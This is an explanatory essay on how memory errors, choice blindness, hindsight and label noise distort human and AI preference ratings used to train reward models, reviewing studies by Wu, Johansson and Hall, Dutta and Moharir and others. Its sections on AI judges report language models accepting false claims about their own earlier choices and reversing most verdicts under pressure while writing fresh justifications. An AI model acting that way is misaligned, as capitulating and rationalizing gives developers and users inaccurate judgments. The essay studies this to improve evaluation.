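### Four kinds of error

In their 2017 review, Lind and colleagues sorted choice-supportive errors into four types. In the invented examples below, a rater has compared two AI responses about fixing a slow laptop and preferred response A.

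| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | A real feature moves to the wrong option | The rater recalls that A warned the user to back up their files, but the warning was in B |
| Fact distortion | A feature stays with its option but its value changes | Both responses were 400 words long, but the rater recalls A as 300 words and B as 600 |
| False memory | The person recalls a feature that neither option had | The rater recalls that A linked to the manufacturer's support page, but neither response did |
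| Selective forgetting | The person forgets features that count against the choice | The rater recalls A's clear steps but not that it named the wrong menu |

If the pipeline has kept both responses, a colleague can catch the first three errors by checking the rater's account against the text. Selective forgetting is harder to catch because everything the rater says may be true.

### How solid the evidence is

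Lind and colleagues found only a dozen papers that met their criteria. They concluded that the evidence was solid only for misattribution in recognition tests, where people see a list of features and say where each came from. All nine papers that looked for this found it. Only two papers examined fact distortion. The evidence for false memories was weak because it came from new features on recognition lists, which people might assign to an option by inference without feeling that they remember them. The evidence for selective forgetting was also weak, and in Mather and colleagues' experiments such forgetting appeared only for good features and only in some scenarios.

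The reliance on recognition tests seriously limits how much the review can show about raters. Seeing a list of features encourages people to guess about the ones they have forgotten. A team lead who asks "what did you think of those two answers?" is asking for free recall. Depping and Freund's study, the only one in the review with clear results from free recall, found no choice-supportive bias in either of its two experiments. The review also left out studies in which people judged options without choosing between them, so it provides little evidence about raters who score one response at a time. None of the studies it covered tested memory after more than two days.

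The memory bias seems to depend on choosing the option, or at least on believing it is the better one. In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel (2006) let some people choose and assigned an option to others. According to Lind and colleagues, people who thought the assignment was random showed no bias towards their option, and if anything slightly favoured the other. People who thought the researchers had picked it in their best interest showed about as much bias as those who had chosen freely. A rater who learns that an expert preferred one response might likewise start to remember it more favourably, though that is a guess.

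Later work suggests that some of the distortion comes before the choice. *Biased Information Encoding Influences Both Gist and Verbatim Post-Decision Memory* (Falco, Erford and DeKay, 2019) describes two online studies, with 506 and 271 people. Participants rated the appeal of each piece of information as they read it, made a choice, and then tried to recall the exact numbers. Their early ratings predicted the direction of their recall errors, but their final choice did not. Gray and DeKay (2022) tested 472 people and found that early ratings also predicted misattribution, selective forgetting and false memory when choice was held constant. The 2019 and 2022 reports are both conference posters, so they give few details. There also seems to be no preregistered direct replication of the experiments from 2000.

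If the bias arises while people are reading the responses, the preference label may already reflect it. Saving the label immediately would then preserve a judgment based on a misreading, and someone would have to reread the responses to detect the error.

It is also unclear how much motives contribute to this bias. Mather and colleagues found it in imaginary choices, where students had little reason to protect their pride. But motives can matter when a choice is embarrassing. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), people who had freely violated their own standards later recalled being more generous than they were (d = 0.42), while those who had kept to their standards showed no bias. Most raters have little reason to be ashamed of a label, but someone who approved a harmful model might be ashamed of that decision.

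### Language models and people explain their choices

Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted these experiments for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. In the memory-based version, 17 models chose between pairs of options taken from Henkel and Mather's study and were then asked which option each feature belonged to. The descriptions were still in the conversation, so the models could refer back to them. Even so, most were more accurate about good features when these belonged to the option they had chosen. Smaller models tended to be more biased, and some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no significant bias. The human figures used for comparison come from Henkel and Mather's 2007 paper, because Zhuang and colleagues did not give people a memory test.

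The 284 human participants, most of them with a degree or studying for one, took only the evaluation-based version, as did 19 models. They chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, and then commented on the neutral ones. GPT-4o scored how favourable each comment was, from −5 to 5. People's comments averaged 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the one they had rejected. One participant, explaining a neutral feature of the chosen candidate, wrote that "results are more important than process."

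Many of the models had a smaller gap between the two scores, and Zhuang and colleagues concluded that some models may be better evaluators than people in this respect. But a small gap doesn't show that a model picks the better candidate.

The human result also doesn't show that choosing caused the slant. Someone who cares more about results than process may have seen a focus on results as a strength from the start, and picked the candidate partly for that reason. To rule this out, the researchers would need a comparison group that commented on the features without choosing, and they don't describe one. The human data also come from a single scenario, and the scores depend on GPT-4o's reading of the comments, although three of the researchers checked a pilot sample of more than 100.

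The study does suggest that people's explanations favour the option they chose even when they don't have to remember anything. If a rater prefers response A and then criticises B's plain style, the criticism may be another expression of the same preference. A developer who treats the comment as independent support for the label is partly counting one judgment twice.

Reminding a model that a choice was its own can strengthen the effect. When Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in one prompt, the gap between the scores for the chosen and rejected options grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that language models became more confident in their first answer when they could see it, even though seeing it gave them no new information. This is a reason to hide a model's earlier verdicts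 when asking it to judge the same responses again.

### When raters work from memory

Raters usually don't need to remember much while they are choosing. For example, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they saw both responses side by side and could add notes. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that annotators reread a response in about half of all trials. Choice-supportive memory therefore probably corrupts few labels at the moment of choosing. The risk is greater when the responses are too long to compare on one screen, or when the tool shows them one after the other. Raters then have to compare the text in front of them with what they remember of the other response, and an early impression could distort that memory before they choose.

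After submitting a label, a rater who is asked about the comparison, perhaps in a meeting about disputed labels or an interview about the guidelines, answers from memory unless they reopen the item. There are reasons to expect mistakes. Two responses to the same prompt tend to cover the same ground, so it is easy to forget which one said what. One study in Lind and colleagues' review found more bias for features that people could compare directly across the options, and another found more when the options were about equally attractive, as many pairs of AI responses are. Raters also judge many pairs in a row, and Sawa and colleagues showed that people selectively forget their wrong guesses within minutes.

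A rater who reopens the responses can check what each one said, but not which one they preferred. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons three days later, seeing the same responses but not their earlier choices. They favoured the same response only 68% of the time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

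The 68% comes from raters choosing again, and some may have had good reasons to change their minds, so it doesn't measure memory. But it suggests that a rater who tried to work out an old choice by rereading the responses might get it wrong about a third of the time. Henkel and Mather's results suggest that the rater's memory of the two responses would then shift to support the wrong answer. To avoid this, the team would have to show the rater the original label along with the responses, after checking that the label points to the response the rater chose.

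Nobody seems to have tested choice-supportive memory directly in people who rate AI. Researchers could ask raters, a week after they chose between two responses, to describe both in their own words and then to assign each feature on a list to one response, the other or neither. A comparison group that read the same responses without choosing would show how much of any bias comes from the choice.

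## Annotators who defended an AI answer they had not chosen

Henkel and Mather waited a week before misleading students about what they had chosen. When people rated AI answers, Wu misled them about their choices roughly a second after they clicked, and most still didn't object.

The 50 participants came from Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, they read a short conversation, saw the two responses side by side and clicked on the one they thought was better. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify their choice in writing. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and no link back to the pair,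 so participants had to rely on memory.

The annotators pointed out the mistake on 18 of the 200 pages where the responses had been swapped. They did not object on the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 annotators did not object to any of their four swaps. Their justifications for the swapped responses were about as long as those for responses they had chosen, and took about as much time to write.

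The confidence interval is slightly too narrow because it was calculated as if the 200 pages were independent, when each person contributed four. In fact, 39 people let all four swaps pass. If every page had had the same 9% chance of an objection, only about 34 would have, so some people were evidently more alert than others. Allowing for this would widen the interval by a point or two on each side. A bigger limitation is that all 50 people were crowdworkers, and specialists or in-house annotators may behave differently.

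### What people wrote about the wrong answer

One pair of responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response saying that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people may have come to associate it with the Devil. The justification page then displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. That claim can't have been the reason for the choice, because it appeared only in the rejected response.

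Wu sorted the justifications from all 200 swapped pages by which response they seemed to describe:

| Category | What the person wrote about | Pages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The mistake itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recalled | Something in the response they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Accepted | Something in the response on the page | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
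| Generic | Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

So people clearly defended an answer they had rejected on 21% of the swapped pages, not 91%. The generic comments would fit almost any response. The recalled comments are harder to interpret. Wu treats them as a sign of implicit memory, in which people fail to notice the swap but still draw on their original choice. But the same comments could come from people who noticed the swap and carried on, or who explained the choice they had just made without reading the response on the justification page.

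Language models did most of this sorting. Two models separately checked each justification for objections, and they agreed every time. A plain statement such as "this is not the answer I selected" is easy to spot, so the count of 18 is probably right. However, the rule was strict, so a person who only criticised the response shown counted as not having noticed.

Deciding which response a comment describes is harder, because two answers to the same question often overlap. Four models sorted the comments first, a manual check changed three borderline cases, and three more models then reviewed the accepted group and moved 13 comments. Wu sorted only the comments from swapped pages. Sorting comments from unswapped pages too would have shown how often a comment seems to describe the wrong response even when the page displays the right one.

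### The stored click was still correct

Wu's software recorded each click before the justification page appeared, so in a real annotation project all 200 preference labels would have matched what people clicked. The 91% result therefore does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. The experiment tested a later step, in which someone asks a rater to explain a choice and takes the explanation as confirmation that the system recorded the right one, and this step failed to catch most substitutions.

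The failure does harm only if something has already gone wrong and someone then relies on the annotator's explanation, as when a team lead "corrects" labels to match comments that raters wrote about the wrong response. Wu mentions one mistake that reversed preferences, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The bug went unnoticed until a manual inspection months after release.

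Wu also links the swap result to a separate experiment on how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. That link would need an estimate of how many labels are wrong in practice, which the swaps can't provide. The participants' ordinary choices are more informative, as they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. This suggests that many of the pairs were close, though it reflects disagreement between people rather than errors of memory. Participants who saw little difference between two responses had little reason to remember or care which one they were defending.

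The experiment also differed from ordinary annotation work. Most raters click without writing a justification, and professional tools often keep both responses on the screen. Wu notes that asking people for a justification could make them more or less likely to notice a swap.

### Stockings and faces

Research on after-the-fact rationalization owes much to a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, which includes the stocking study described earlier. When the interviewers, posing as consumer researchers, asked the 52 passers-by directly whether the position of the stockings could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had been trying, without success, to influence people by changing how the garments smelled, and hadn't set out to study position.

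In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, as "ocean–moon" might prompt "Tide". On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the prompted answers from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they offered explanations such as "My mother uses Tide."

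Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often everyday explanations are mistaken. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe how they compared the stockings without knowing that position influenced their choice. Even if this is right, a developer still can't rely on a rater's explanation to find out what produced a label.

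Another weakness of the stocking study is that it only works for groups, because some shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair for other reasons and nobody can tell which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect the error in individuals. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two women's faces, 15 times. Three of those times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

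People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including every suspicion they voiced afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They did not notice more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

People's explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some, like Wu's accepted comments, mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others could only have been about the face the person had chosen, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

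The researchers then described a similar experiment to the people who had shown no suspicion and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. So a team shouldn't be reassured if its raters say they would spot a wrong label.

### What a swap does to later choices and memories

A person who has accepted a swap may come to prefer the option they defended. In a later experiment, reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. The second time, people chose the same face as before in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. The researchers selected the swapped pairs at random, so the swap very probably caused the difference.

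People stuck to their original choice 43.8% of the time when they hadn't noticed the swap, compared with 82.5% when they had. Part of that gap may exist because people with strong preferences are more likely both to notice a swap and to repeat their choice.

Looking at the rejected face for longer doesn't seem to explain the change. In a follow-up, 20 people spent ten seconds looking at the face they had rejected, with no pretence that they had chosen it, and they kept to their first choice 78.3% of the time. A group of 20 who received swaps did so about 62% of the time. With groups this small, the difference was only just statistically significant.

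Swaps can also change what people remember choosing. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, had 37 students make 36 choices between faces on a computer, and the software made a swap in eight of those choices. About 15 minutes later, the students saw one face from each pair next to a new face. They had to pick the one they had seen before and say whether they had chosen it. They recognised about nine in ten of the faces, whether or not there had been a swap. But they correctly remembered whether they had chosen the face only 43.6% of the time after swaps they had missed, compared with 78.1% for ordinary choices.

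But the evidence on memory is mixed. Pärnamets and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which people rated faces with numbers and then received false feedback about their ratings. The feedback didn't make them any worse at recalling their original ratings.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) showed people false versions of their own answers to political questions and found lasting shifts in their views (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*). In the experiment described in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the shift was still present about a week later and was largest among people who had been free to explain the answers they hadn't given.

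If a tool asks raters to justify their choices as a quality check but displays the wrong response, writing the justification might strengthen their new preference for that response. It is unclear whether the preference would carry over to other items, since the experiments with faces repeated the same pairs and annotators rarely see a pair twice. Suppose a rater who prefers detailed answers has to defend a short one because of a bug, and begins to favour short answers. Their later choices would accurately reflect the new preference, and the database would contain no sign that the bug had caused it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

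### People who notice and say nothing

All of these experiments depend on people speaking up when something looks wrong. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs, and on eight of 30 trials the computer showed them the rejected photograph as their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

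The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. The researchers then told them about the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. The ten people who had never objected identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who objected to some swaps but not others had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the software had made an error.

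Participants' pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they had said nothing about the swap. Earlier researchers had found a similar response and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues think surprise is more likely, because participants could identify many of the swaps afterwards.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, gave weaker results. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had silently noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. This may be too high, because someone who knows their own taste and remembers which picture they had to explain could work out afterwards that there had been a swap, even if they hadn't noticed it at the time. The researchers acknowledge that such inferences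 may have influenced the answers.

We don't know how many of Wu's participants noticed a swap without saying so. If they did this at the rate found for colour photographs, about 15% of the swaps went unnoticed, and at the rate found for faces, about 64% did. Both figures are well below 91%, but text may be more or less memorable than either kind of picture.

Some of Wu's participants also seem to have noticed swaps without objecting. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and nine more never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Even so, the people who described it had let most of their own swaps pass. The detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. Grassi and colleagues included explanations that clearly referred to the original picture. If all of Wu's recalled comments were counted too,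 the detection rate would rise from 9% to 43.5%. That is an upper limit, because many of those comments were probably less explicit.

Wu argues that a rater who notices an error and says nothing has the same effect on the data as one who never noticed, so the distinction makes no difference to a feedback pipeline. That is true of the data already collected, but the two cases need different remedies. Raters who don't notice the error need a record of their original click to correct them, while those who notice and stay silent may only need an easy way to object.

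People may object more often when they have an easy way to do so. Pärnamets and colleagues gave their students a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face", and the students used it on 62.8% of swapped trials. Other features of that study may have contributed, so the comparison with Wu's 9% is only suggestive. Crowdworkers may also be more reluctant to object than students because they have approval records to protect. Wu accepted only people whose previous clients had approved at least 95% of their work, and such workers might prefer not to tell a client that the website is broken.

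### AI judges that reverse their decisions

Many developers now use language models instead of human raters to compare responses. Wu tested fifteen such models on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model first chose a response and gave its reasons. In one version of the test, Wu then calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. In another, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.

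Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake when it was stated calmly, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had criticised response A as "unhelpful and repetitive", but after Wu thanked it for choosing A, it praised A as clear and relevant and criticised B.

The models had an advantage over people because they could check their first answer, which was still in the conversation. Wu made checking harder by having them first give only a letter, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu highlights this jump in the paper's summary, but it wasn't typical, and six models remained nearly perfect.

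Pressure had a much larger effect. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim about their choice.) Most of these models could identify their choice when Wu misstated it, so they gave in without having lost track of it. Many of the pairs were close, and changing the answer might be reasonable for some of them. But the pressure always favoured the rejected response, whatever its quality, so a judge that gives in nine times out of ten mostly reports the opposite of its first opinion.

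In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) studied the same weakness in more detail with two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 100 pairs of responses. After each decision, they challenged the judge by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or arguing for the other response. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions overall, and 74% when told that experts disagreed.

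Where human preferences were available, 64% of these reversals moved away from them. The judges reversed wrong decisions slightly more often than right ones (54% against 45%), but most of their original decisions had been right, so the challenges did more harm than good. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the decisions they would reverse, because it was never below 70 out of 100.

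In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's first decision, so about half of the challenges supported that decision. The judges reversed only 19.4% of their decisions and did not tend overall to move towards the response the challenge favoured. If the judges' decisions would otherwise have stayed the same, these figures imply that they reversed about 18% of the time when the challenge opposed their decision and about 21% of the time when it supported it.

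This strange result suggests that the judges were reacting to being questioned, and hardly to what the challenge said. It is also hard to reconcile with the 49% in the main test, where every challenge opposed the judge's decision. Differences in wording might explain the discrepancy, but the 49% is best treated as the result of one set of challenges, not as a general rate at which AI judges back down.

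When a judge reversed a decision, it usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one, with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 is complete overlap. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign of after-the-fact rationalization, and it may be. But a judge that changed its verdict for a good reason would also need new reasons, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two explanations of the *same* verdict usually overlap.

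Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies and may hold up better or worse, but the problem would be easy to overlook in any model. When Dutta and Moharir repeated the original question, the judges changed only 2 of 200 decisions, so a developer who tested them by asking everything twice would have found them 99% consistent. When asked in neutral terms to reconsider, the judges changed no decisions.

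## Why agreement and accuracy checks miss altered judgments

Developers usually check human ratings by testing whether a reward model predicts labels it did not see in training and by measuring how often raters agree with one another. Both results can look normal even after many judgments have changed. Repeating a question can be similarly misleading with AI judges, which looked almost perfectly consistent when asked the same question twice.

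### Reward models trained on reversed labels

To see how wrong labels affect a reward model, Wu reversed a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset that also supplied the pairs for the swap experiment with people. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and Wu left the test labels unchanged. At each rate, Wu trained five reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three based on Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

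The models learned by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt x, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response labelled as better, y_l is the other response, r is the model's score, and σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. That difference is the reward margin. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 0.1 gives 0.64, and a margin of −1, where the model scores the wrong response higher, gives 1.31.

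Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs with a margin above zero. Margins of 2 and 0.1 both count as correct, so a model's preferences can become much weaker with little loss of accuracy.

Random reversals have just this effect. Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and someone reverses a fraction s of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s.

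This stays above one-half until s reaches 50%, so a well-trained model should still rank A first. But its margin, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of A, starts shrinking immediately. The last column below shows how much accuracy DeBERTa lost in Wu's experiment.

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Ideal margin for this pair | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
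| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Wu estimates that DeBERTa's average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. By the arithmetic above, the margin should halve when about 15% to 25% of labels are wrong, for pairs on which 60% to 95% of people agree. This fits DeBERTa but not Gemma. Wu suggests that larger models may withstand bad labels better, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

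Smaller margins do no harm by themselves, since a developer could scale the scores back up if every margin shrank in proportion. But the rankings changed too. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa and the clean model preferred different responses on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of the changes cancelled out. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some close calls might have changed after any retraining, so the bad labels may not account for the whole 11.3%.

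The models also relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

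Surprisingly, reversed labels seem to do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu points out that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on training, and the formula partly supports this. A pair pushes on the model with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.50 when the margin is 0 and only 0.12 when it is 2. But reversing the label on the clearer pair makes it push in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88, so the formula alone would suggest that reversed labels do more damage on clear pairs. The finding needs replication. If it holds, it is a problem for human feedback, because people are least consistent on close pairs.

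### Picking the best of 64 answers

Wu used a best-of-N test to find out whether a damaged reward model leads to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then selected its highest-scoring answer from the first 1, 2, 4, and so on up to all 64. The clean reward model scored the selected answers.

Choosing answers with the clean model raised the score by 0.335 on its own scale. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero, no better than picking at random. Yet even the 50% model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore always see apparent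 progress.

The best-of-N result is less alarming than it sounds. An accuracy check would easily have caught the model that gave no gain, because its accuracy had fallen to chance. The worrying cases are those with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, where the gain was smaller but accuracy looked nearly normal. The judge was also a reward model trained on the same dataset, so the test measured departures from that model rather than from what people would have preferred.

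Wu chose all of these error rates, and nobody has measured how many preference labels are wrong because a rater misremembered a choice. The reward-model results apply only when a false memory affects the stored labels, for example when a rater edits an old label to match it.

HH-RLHF contained errors before Wu added any. Its researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time, from which Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were noise. The true figure may be higher. If researchers and annotators picked the worse answer equally often and independently, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time.

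Other tests can detect the damage. A statistical comparison of one corrupted model with one clean model detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption every time. A comparison using several models of each kind detected every level of corruption. But both tests require a clean model, and a team that has overwritten its original labels may be unable to train one.

Wu's test labels were also clean, but in practice the same raters often supply both training and test labels. Random errors in the test labels would at least lower the measured accuracy. But if all the raters lean the same way after learning an outcome, the reward model will learn to lean that way too, and its biased judgments will be scored as correct because they match the test labels.

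### Three raters learn of the same bad result

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. It can rise simply because the raters have all learned the outcome, yet most teams treat high agreement as a sign of good data.

Suppose three raters read an AI system's advice to a customer and decide whether it was acceptable. Without knowing the outcome, they would call it unacceptable with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. If they knew that the customer had followed the advice and lost money, those probabilities would rise to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the raters work independently.

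Two raters agree if both call the advice unacceptable or both call it acceptable. If their probabilities are p and q, the chance of agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Raters | Agreement in foresight | Agreement in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| First and third | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Second and third | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The advice hasn't changed, and the raters have learned nothing new about what it contained. Sometimes a bad result reveals a flaw everyone had missed, which justifies some of the extra agreement. But the average would rise to 0.72 even if the customer had just been unlucky.

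The usual filters would make this worse. The rule described earlier in effect keeps only items on which all three annotators agree. This item would have a 23% chance of entering the dataset if they judged it in foresight and a 58% chance if they judged it in hindsight. The chance that most of them call the advice unacceptable would rise from 45% to 93%.

Many teams use a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is

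κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often each rater uses each label, so it depends on the mix of labels as well as on the raters. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists label imbalance among the factors that affect reliability estimates.

If every item in a batch were like the bad advice, kappa would be 0 before and after the result. The raters would agree more often in hindsight, but only because each would say "unacceptable" more often.

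Real batches usually contain good results too, and then the correction for chance agreement fails. Suppose half of the outputs turn out well, and the raters call those outputs unacceptable with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Each rater then says "unacceptable" half the time across the batch, so chance agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is still 0.72, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. If the raters had judged in foresight and every output had looked as doubtful as the first one, kappa would have been 0. A manager would probably conclude that the raters had become much better at judging advice, when they had only learned which customers lost money.

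More generally, Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they share a misreading or a mistaken assumption. In measurement theory, agreement is evidence that a measurement is *reliable* (people can repeat it), but not that it is *valid* (it measures what it is supposed to measure).

### Few teams compare raters with themselves

Test-retest reliability is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. It can reveal changes in a rater's judgments that don't show up in agreement between raters. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, suggest measuring both. If raters disagree with one another but each is stable over time, the task is probably subjective. If they also disagree with their own earlier labels, the items may be ambiguous or the raters careless.

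They expect that raters will rarely agree with one another while disagreeing with their own earlier ratings. The exceptions they mention are systematic errors and broad changes in values, such as those that followed the #MeToo movement. The same pattern could also appear within a day if raters learned of an outcome between the two ratings.

In one experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks such as deciding whether a post was offensive. They repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for typical texts. Experts also sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not match the patterns of agreement. Measuring self-agreement and agreement between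 annotators can therefore show that labels are unstable, but there is little evidence yet that it can show why.

Few papers report whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, report this test-retest reliability. Many of the other papers had no ratings to check. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen of them didn't give enough information to work out how long raters waited between ratings, and most of the others had raters repeat the items within a single session, when they might have remembered their answers.

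NLP papers often don't report even the agreement between raters, especially when people are evaluating a model's output. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where they used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025.

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked as annotators, nine of whom had also managed annotation projects. Very few had measured test-retest reliability. One seemed not to have heard of it and asked, "Like, check over your own work?" Another called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging an annotator's quality.

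Most of the managers tried to reach high agreement between raters because they felt outsiders wouldn't accept their data without it, although several acknowledged that agreement doesn't show the labels are correct. Nearly all of the interviewees also checked whether a sample of labels seemed right, usually without recording what they found. If the person checking already knows the outcome, this check is open to the same bias as the ratings. The interviewees were all North American researchers, so companies that run large annotation projects may work differently.

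Cost is one reason to avoid asking raters to judge the same items twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a cheaper check that needs no repeated items. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, but also C to A, the three judgments are inconsistent. The method works poorly for ordinary preference labels, because someone who picks at random between two options, with no ties allowed, will be consistent on 75% of such triplets. It would also miss hindsight bias. A rater who learns that answer A caused a failure may rank it below B and C in every comparison, and those judgments would be consistent even if the rater had first thought A was the best.

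### Perhaps the rater never had a stable preference

A rater's second answer may differ from the first because the rater never had a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in human feedback on AI. They draw on 1960s research into political opinion, which found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. Respondents who don't have an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others weigh real considerations but form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind first.

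Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a stable preference:

- **Temporal consistency:** does the rater give the same item a similar rating at another time?
- **Framing consistency:** does the rating survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact?
- **Order consistency:** does the rater prefer the same response when the two appear in the opposite order?
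- **Cross-item consistency:** does the rater take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

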